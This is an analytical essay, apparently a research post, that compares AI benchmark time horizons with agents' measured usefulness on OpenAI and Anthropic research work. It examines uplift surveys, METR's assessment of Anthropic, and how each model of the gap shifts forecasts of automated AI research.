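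The choice of success rate matters more. The 46% success rate on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, combined with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, implies a 50% horizon of about two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is narrower at 50% than at 80% because success falls more slowly with task length on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, and agents fail at a fair number of short tasks.

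Some of those short tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a file it has no permission to open. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, along with doubts about the ECI and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.4 but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.3, which would be enough to explain most of the unusually large difference between OpenAI's two horizons. If a fifth were impossible, an agent couldn't reach 80% on tasks of any length.

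Whose time is estimated could matter most, because METR times newcomers and OpenAI's figures are for its own researchers. If newcomers at OpenAI needed 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's codebase, a 12-minute job would take them 1 to 3.6 hours, and most of the gap would disappear. If some tasks were also impossible, the gap could disappear completely.

Task selection has the opposite effect. People presumably delegate tasks that they expect an agent to handle, so a horizon for all of OpenAI's research work would probably be shorter than 12 minutes, and the ratio larger.

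The comparison is decent evidence that agents do worse on AI companies' own work than benchmarks suggest. But the delay could be anywhere from a few months to a year and a half or more, depending mostly on who does the timing. OpenAI could cheaply reduce this uncertainty by paying outside contractors to do a sample of the delegated tasks.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A constant mismatch in who does the timing can't explain the slower growth.

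Four months is a short time to establish a trend, however. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the benchmark horizon would grow by a factor of 2.2 over four months. If the field horizon grew more slowly, with r = 0.8, it would grow by a factor of 1.9. Small changes in the tasks could hide this difference. For example, if the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 12%, the 80% horizon would fall by about a quarter even if the agents were just as capable.

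Delegation, like pull requests on GitHub, could hide progress if researchers gave the newer agents harder tasks of the same length. The slow growth that Naam found is therefore weak evidence for a shallower slope. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had given its June and October agents the same tasks.

### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has not published an internal task horizon, but it has asked employees how much AI helps them. LessWrong user wunan pointed to an Anthropic system card (the safety document released with a model) in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. According to Kwa, the median in Anthropic's survey was 4x in March 2026. By November, Cotra was citing informal reports of about 12x from staff using internal models.

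Taken at face value, these figures suggest that usefulness tripled between March and November. But the first figure covers heavy users and the last comes from informal reports, so part of the increase may be due to differences in who answered and what they were asked about.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains a 4x uplift with a thought experiment in which every technical employee has no AI but can do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. If the uplift is really 4x, Anthropic should be indifferent between that arrangement and its current one. The author thinks an uplift that large is very unlikely. An employee who answers "4x" may instead be thinking of the coding tasks on which AI helps most.

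Estimates elsewhere were lower. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median reported gain was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. On one version of the value question, respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. This growth is much slower than the reports from Anthropic suggest. METR still had doubts about the size of these gains, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates.

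In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce the 4x uplift in Anthropic's March survey to about 2.7x. There is no good reason to think the error has stayed the same since then, but the correction shows the survey is compatible with an uplift well below 4x.

In May 2026, METR published a review of how Anthropic's February risk report had used a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

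METR agreed the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended bigger samples and finer response options. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including the survey itself. These criticisms apply to the February survey, and Anthropic may have improved later ones. But the calibration problem affects any survey of this kind, and it weakens high estimates of uplift as much as low ones.

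### Kwa's derivation from code output

Counts of merged code don't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. At Anthropic, code merged per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

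Kwa tried to work out how much research an eightfold rise in code implies. His starting point is that research output depends on two inputs, code and everything else, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, researcher uplift U is

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI (not the β in METR's curve). With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83x.

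A more general model lets σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, differ from the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, then

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ, but for each value of σ an eightfold rise in code fixes the other quantities:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
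|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, other work is the bottleneck, so people write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, and they spend the time saved on the bottleneck. When σ is high, code is a good substitute for other work, so a smaller speed-up is enough to lead people to spend most of the day coding. The cancellation is partly luck, since it is most complete when M is close to e² (about 7.4).

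Kwa rules out values of σ below 0.5 because they would require implausibly fast coding and leave researchers spending very little time on it. Demirer and colleagues estimated a value of 0.25 for GitHub developers, although for a somewhat different quantity. In Kwa's model, that value would mean an hour of coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times as productive. Either research differs a lot from publishing software, or much of the extra code isn't worth much.

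The result is more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because most people he asked found that reasonable. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is exactly 2x. The studies Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that developers spend 9% to 61% of their time coding, which would give an uplift of 1.2x to 3.6x.

Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.33x and 2.66x under his preferred assumptions. The uplift would be lower still if AI makes code wordier. In METR's first trial, the ten developers with data for both conditions wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this lowers Anthropic's code output from 8 times its old level to 4.4 times, and the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that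 wordiness explains that much of the rise at Anthropic, because AI was already writing most of the code there when output went from 2.5 to 8 times its old level.

The possibility that AI is producing barely useful code is harder to rule out. People at METR have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for one quick check. They would not have done either by hand. Kwa's central estimate is still about 2.5x from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

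An uplift of around 2x seems reasonable for mid-2026, but the derivation doesn't help much in choosing between a lag and a gap. It assumes that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress, so they write extra code only when it is worth the time. The weak pass-through at Chen and Stratton's firms puts that assumption in doubt, and a test of the persistent-gap model would need to establish whether it holds.

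### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work rose during 2026. In April, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI's effect fell well short of doubling the pace of progress and was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic said in the public version of an August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a
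 speedup above 2 plausible.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the Risk Report.

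METR published the review alongside its wider assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

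The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. Adding the latest internal models makes that explanation much less convincing and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

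Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Under the first explanation, the headline figure would overstate how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. Anything calculated from that figure therefore depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

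METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times that pace.

The evidence Anthropic redacted includes material on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety research. Because METR saw so much internal data, its assessment is better evidence than a staff survey, but it is closer to an expert opinion than to a published experiment.

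### Cotra's inference to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than 2x.

Capabilities improve because companies use more computing power for training and researchers find ways to get more from it. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that methods would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. That range would follow if methods had previously supplied between half and two thirds of progress. She widens it to 2–3x because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

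Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone doesn't speed up the discovery of better methods by the same amount. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, discovery speeds up by the square root of the labor uplift. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast would then require a labor uplift of 4x to 9x.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work and the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift is now about 10x. She means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

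The first two steps are sensitive to the starting figure. This table repeats them for several estimates of the overall acceleration, assuming that methods used to supply half to two thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the speed-up:

| Overall acceleration | Improvement in methods | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's range) | 1.5–1.6x | 2–3x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.6–1.8x | 3x |
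| 1.9x (Anthropic's models) | 2.4–2.8x | 6–8x |
| 3x (high end of METR's range) | 4–5x | 16–25x |

At 1.4x, the result is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5x for the second quarter. At 1.9x, either uplift would need to have roughly tripled since then, or AI would need to be helping a great deal with work other than coding. These figures also depend on the weight given to labor. Kwa cites an estimate of 0.55 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which would lower Cotra's range from 4–9x, based on a weight of 0.5, to about 3.5–7.4x.

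Cotra notes that 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff reported informally, but such reports are unreliable, so they support the 10x figure only modestly. A tenfold uplift also requires that work AI can't speed up took less than a tenth of researchers' time to begin with, unless they found ways to do less of it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

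OpenAI's success rates are also hard to reconcile with a 10x uplift. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a researcher two hours, and the researcher spends ten minutes per task instructing it and checking the result. If the researcher does the failed tasks by hand, the average task takes 70 minutes, an uplift of 1.7x. Repeated attempts and partly useful results could raise this, but reaching 10x would take much higher success rates. Anthropic's internal models may achieve them, but outsiders can't tell without an internal task horizon from Anthropic. On the public evidence, an uplift between 2x and 6x seems more likely than 10x.

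### What the AECI leaves open

The AECI combines benchmark scores, so it can't show that usefulness kept pace with them. A doubling in its growth rate means only that scores are rising twice as fast, which is compatible with both a constant lag and a persistent gap. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

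METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI is less circular. If AI caused most of the speed-up, models must be doing a lot of useful work at Anthropic, which is good evidence against a low ceiling. But their usefulness may not have grown as fast as their scores. A company can raise scores faster by using AI for work that is easy to grade, such as building training tasks with automatic graders or running experiments with quick, clear results. Models could then speed up benchmark progress a great deal while improving more slowly at choosing research directions.

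OpenAI is well placed to settle this because it tracks both its own version of the ECI and agents' success on real research tasks. It could run successive models on a fixed set of those tasks and compare how fast the two measures grow. If the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks doubled with every five points on its index, as METR's roughly did when the ECI launched, the slope would be about 1. If the horizon consistently grew by less than that, it would be much better evidence of a widening gap than Naam's comparison of June with October.

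## How each model changes forecasts of automated AI research

Suppose a forecaster reads the date of a milestone off a benchmark trend, as if benchmark and field horizons were the same. If there is a constant lag, the milestone arrives L months later than forecast, however far away it is. If field horizons also double more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay grows by another

n · (d_f − d_b) months

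Here n is the number of times the field horizon must still double to reach the required level, and d_f and d_b are the doubling times of the field and benchmark horizons. If the field horizon has a ceiling below that level, the milestone is never reached.

In this invented example, the benchmark horizon is now 32 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the field horizon is one hour. The table gives the number of months until the field horizon reaches a work-month (167 hours) or a work-year (2,000 hours):

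| Assumption | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| No gap (field horizon is really 32 hours) | 9 | 21 |
| Constant lag of 18 months | 27 | 39 |
| Field horizon doubles every 4.5 months (r = 0.8) | 33 | 49 |
| Field horizon doubles every 7 months (r = 0.51) | 52 | 77 |
| Ceiling of 100 hours | Never | Never |

The lag delays both milestones by 18 months, but slower growth delays the more distant milestone more. A field horizon of one hour in December 2026 would reach one work-month in early 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in spring 2031 if it doubled every 7 months.

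A fixed ratio gives the same dates as a constant lag until AI starts to speed up AI research. After that, faster progress shortens the delay from a fixed ratio but not the delay from slow adoption. Since AI companies will probably adopt their own models quickly, forecasts of automated research depend mostly on gaps in capability.

### Extending the time-horizon trend in AI 2027

AI 2027 estimated in April 2025 when a company would have a superhuman coder. It defined this as an AI system that would let the company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition did not include deciding which experiments to run.

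In one of their two methods, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic extended METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's figure was six months for real work, measured by how long the best people take, but ten years for tasks like METR's, timed METR's way. This implies a fixed ratio of 20, partly because the two figures measure different people's time. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

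The delay caused by that ratio depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or six years at the 4.5 months per doubling that the forecasters assumed. But Lifland put a 45% chance on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, which would shorten the total to about three years. The factor of 20 accounts for 19 months of the six years, but less than five months of the three.

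With that acceleration, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, so almost any fixed gap in capability adds only a minor delay. The early dates therefore depend heavily on the assumption of acceleration. The forecasters defended it partly by analogy with people, for whom the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, but they conceded that the analogy might not hold for AI.

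### The gaps after RE-Bench

The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, started from the date when AI would reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best human on each task. The best score was then about 0.6, and a fitted S-shaped curve reached 1.5 during 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many months each remaining gap would take at the 2024 pace of progress:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
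|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI development | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The median of the total would be higher because each estimate has a long upper tail. But the simulation shortened the calendar time by letting AI speed up research.

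FutureSearch expected the shortest wait for longer time horizons, so its later date comes entirely from the other rows. The forecasters disagree about how benchmark skill carries over to real work, but hardly at all about the benchmark trend.

FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz called the missing tests and instructions the biggest crux. Developers train AI systems on feedback from people, from models that imitate people, or from automatic tests. If a software task takes a person six months, Schwarz argued, building an AI that can do it will take about that long too, because researchers need that long to produce or check examples. This is too strong as a general rule, since a company can check many examples at once and train on shorter pieces of the work. But his argument explains why FutureSearch didn't expect longer horizons alone to solve the problem.

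In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, hiding the score set models back by about three months. As a rough check, this is closer to Jurkovic's estimate than to FutureSearch's 18 months, though each task still had a definite score.

Schwarz considered a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line project different in kind from the smaller edits used to train models. Creating realistic training examples of such changes would be slow. The other forecasters relied on an estimate that the price of running a model falls 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected a tenfold fall. A hundredfold cut takes 14 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower. Schwarz's biggest worry among the unlisted gaps was that teams of agents would have to agree on an approach, divide up a project and combine the results.

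After allowing for factors outside the models, the medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. In a forecast with a long upper tail, the most likely year can come well before the median.

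### Uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone. It now forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons for the change. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend will accelerate, and the assumed acceleration can change the forecast enormously.

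The level of coding uplift that would amount to automated coding is clearer than the equivalent time horizon. If engineers with AI get 20 times as much done as engineers without it, a company that had to choose between its engineers and the AI would probably keep the AI. The forecasters also expect uplift to grow more steadily than time horizons, so forecasts based on uplift depend less on assumptions about acceleration.

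The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the ECI. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year in August. Customers' spending is easier to observe than uplift, but it is less closely tied to coding ability because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company sells rather than uses for research. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters expected this to slow to five- to sevenfold a year.

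Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the update, was struck that all three anchors gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the anchors aren't independent, because the same people chose the parameters for each. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might still have leaned towards confirming their existing views.

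### The three-parameter model

The update also includes a simple version of the uplift forecast, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of a person's speed that comes from AI. If U₀ is uplift today, U_AC is uplift at the Automated Coder milestone and D is the doubling time of (uplift − 1), then

months to Automated Coder = D · log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

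Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings or 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Months | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Requirement of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
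| Uplift today of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| Uplift today of 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |

The requirement affects the forecast least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the AI Futures Project's full model, adds less than four months. Forecasts based on time horizons were much more sensitive to the requirement, because estimates of the required horizon ranged from days to centuries.

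The forecast is sensitive to today's uplift when that uplift is close to 1. Lowering it from 1.2x to 1.04x divides (uplift − 1) by five and adds nearly a year to the forecast. Both values come from METR's second developer trial, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound because of that trial's selection problems.

The forecast wait is proportional to the doubling time, so raising the doubling time from 5 months to 10 raises the wait from 21 months to 42. If real-world usefulness grows more slowly than benchmark scores, its doubling time will be longer. Someone who could measure uplift well at several dates would not need to know the lag or the ratio between horizons to make the forecast.

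Neither the simple model nor the full one includes a ceiling on coding. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, so it always reaches 100% at some capability level. The forecasters think it unrealistic that people would remain better at some important coding tasks forever. They may be right about ability, but if the time people spend checking AI's work capped uplift at 5x, for example, uplift would never reach 20x. The strong form of the persistent-gap model therefore conflicts with the structure of the forecast, and no choice of the three parameters can represent it.

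### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are for progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. These are its authors' medians:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
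| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's enlarged task set and results for new models. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

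The faster doubling time probably mattered more than the lower requirement. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and about two hours at 80%. Reaching a work-year from two hours takes roughly ten doublings, so shortening each by 1.5 months brings the date forward by 15 months. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about another six months.

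The authors' forecasts still differed widely in August. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ended in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. Lifland shifted the model's dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead suggested that models' judgment and alignment could hold back coding automation if they improved more slowly than technical skill. Uplift growth would then slow, as in a persistent-gap model.

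In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. They found quantitative measures advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, and at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

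The average pace may give too early a date for automated research. Uplift, the measure most directly related to automating research, had fallen much further behind the scenario than the other measures. Part of that shortfall came from the authors lowering their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, so not all of it can be attributed to slow growth. But averaging uplift with faster-moving measures hides a gap that matters to forecasters.

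### From automated coding to automated research

The table's last row is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It has to choose and interpret experiments as well as write the code for them, so forecasting it in 2027 implies that Lifland's date for automated coding became at least two years earlier in three months.

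The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated a pace 1.9 times the historical one and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues combined these estimates to get an AI-driven pace of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7x. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November. It also came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

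They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Median date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with an AI-driven pace of 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extending growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
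| Extending the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The method closest to people's actual work gives the latest date, more than a year after the earliest. This is partly because the full model lets AI speed up AI research further, which the uplift extrapolation leaves out. But the early date also depends heavily on benchmarks. METR's 1.9x is the growth rate of an index of benchmark scores, and a typical run of the full model reproduces the resulting 1.7x only if AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026.

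That is possible but far from established. The evidence that models choose experiments better than experts comes from problems with ready-made scores, and Claude Fable 5 did barely better than chance when choosing between research proposals. If models raised the AECI mainly by speeding up easily checked work, the full model would overestimate their research taste and predict too early a date.

The public can also check the 1.9x estimate more easily than the 80% share or the resulting 1.7x. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, notes that a published curve supports the 1.9x, while the other two figures depend much more on METR's judgment of internal evidence. Replacing 1.9x with METR's estimate of 1.4x for all developers' models, while keeping the 80% share, would lower the AI-driven pace to about 1.3x.

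One economist-style objection is that AI may have caused only part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments when they become more productive. According to a model by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of this computing power would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, so AI would have needed to contribute less.

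This makes faster progress weaker evidence of highly capable AI researchers. The progress is just as real, and more experiments could sustain it for a while. But its cause matters later, because a company can't increase its experiment budget above trend indefinitely.

Tadepalli also distinguishes automating AI research from automating other work. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Even if AI research is automated on schedule, collecting the data needed to master other fields could take longer, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step.

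### Self-reported uplift

Forecasting from uplift avoids translating a benchmark horizon into usefulness, but it requires measuring uplift. Kokotajlo's median doubling time relied partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term ECI trend, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

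With this correction, the uplift forecast still depends on benchmarks. If the newest model's benchmark scores overstate its lead, the correction is too large and the true doubling time is shorter. The two surveys also asked different groups and summarized their answers differently. The earlier figure was a median for people selected from the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one was a geometric mean.

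The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't affect the growth rate as long as the exaggeration isn't increasing. This holds only if they exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. Suppose instead that they always overstate their total speed by a factor of 1.2. The true figures would be 1.04x and 3.3x, and uplift minus 1 would have grown 56-fold instead of twelvefold. A constant bias can therefore make growth look much too slow as well as making the level look too high. Any doubling time calculated from a starting uplift near 1 is very sensitive to small errors in that uplift.

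The forecast varies even more with the survey question used to estimate uplift. Anthropic's staff reported 12x in informal Slack polls, which Tadepalli says they answered by choosing an emoji. If that were coding uplift, Kokotajlo's other parameters would put the Automated Coder four months away. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts to an uplift of about 1.3x. Starting from 1.3x, the same model puts the Automated Coder 30 months away.

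The 1.3x figure is probably too low for this purpose, because OpenAI's question used an earlier AI as the baseline rather than work without AI. If GPT-5.2 had itself provided an uplift of 1.3x, the total would be about 1.7x and the wait would be 24 months. Both companies also measured research work in general, while the 20x requirement is for coding.

OpenAI's way of asking is still better, because people have to think about their whole job when they are asked what they would sacrifice. Tadepalli's conversion implies that a company whose researchers were really 7 times as fast with frontier AI would rather lose 98% of them than lose the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

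Even an excellent measurement of uplift would leave much disagreement about how much that uplift speeds up overall AI progress, and therefore the arrival of automated research. Redwood Research thinks AI progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8 times. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be about 40x if its staff's estimate of 4x were right.

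### Growth rates and the remaining disagreement

The forecast date depends less on the gap's current size than on how fast the gap grows. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this ratio isn't growing quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a ratio of 2 or 3 delays the forecast date by four to six months, while Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI delays it by about 18 months. The more than tenfold difference between the two estimates therefore moves the date by only about a year.

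By contrast, lengthening the field doubling time from 3.6 months to 7 adds about two years to the wait for a work-month horizon, and lengthening the doubling time of (uplift − 1) from 5 months to 10 adds almost as much. In 2025, FutureSearch reached its later date by estimating longer delays for most gaps, but those estimates were also judgments about how quickly models would improve at work that lacks good benchmarks.

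Past forecasting errors don't settle which growth rate to use. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months took between six and 18 months. This could reflect a fixed lag of up to a year or a slowdown by a factor of up to three. Something forecast to take two years would take at most three years with the lag, but up to six with the slowdown.

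Forecasters who have recently moved to earlier dates mostly expect progress on checkable work to carry over to other work. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields with checkable answers. This inference is more convincing for AI research than for most jobs because researchers can measure whether a training method works, but it is less convincing for deciding which methods deserve a large and expensive test.

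Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This is compatible with a moderate persistent gap. With r = 0.8, the wait for a work-month horizon grows from 27 months to 33, and this six-month difference is smaller than the disagreements about present uplift. A persistent gap would delay automated research well beyond the end of the decade only if the slope were closer to 0.5, the milestone required horizons far longer than a month, or some part of the work had a ceiling.
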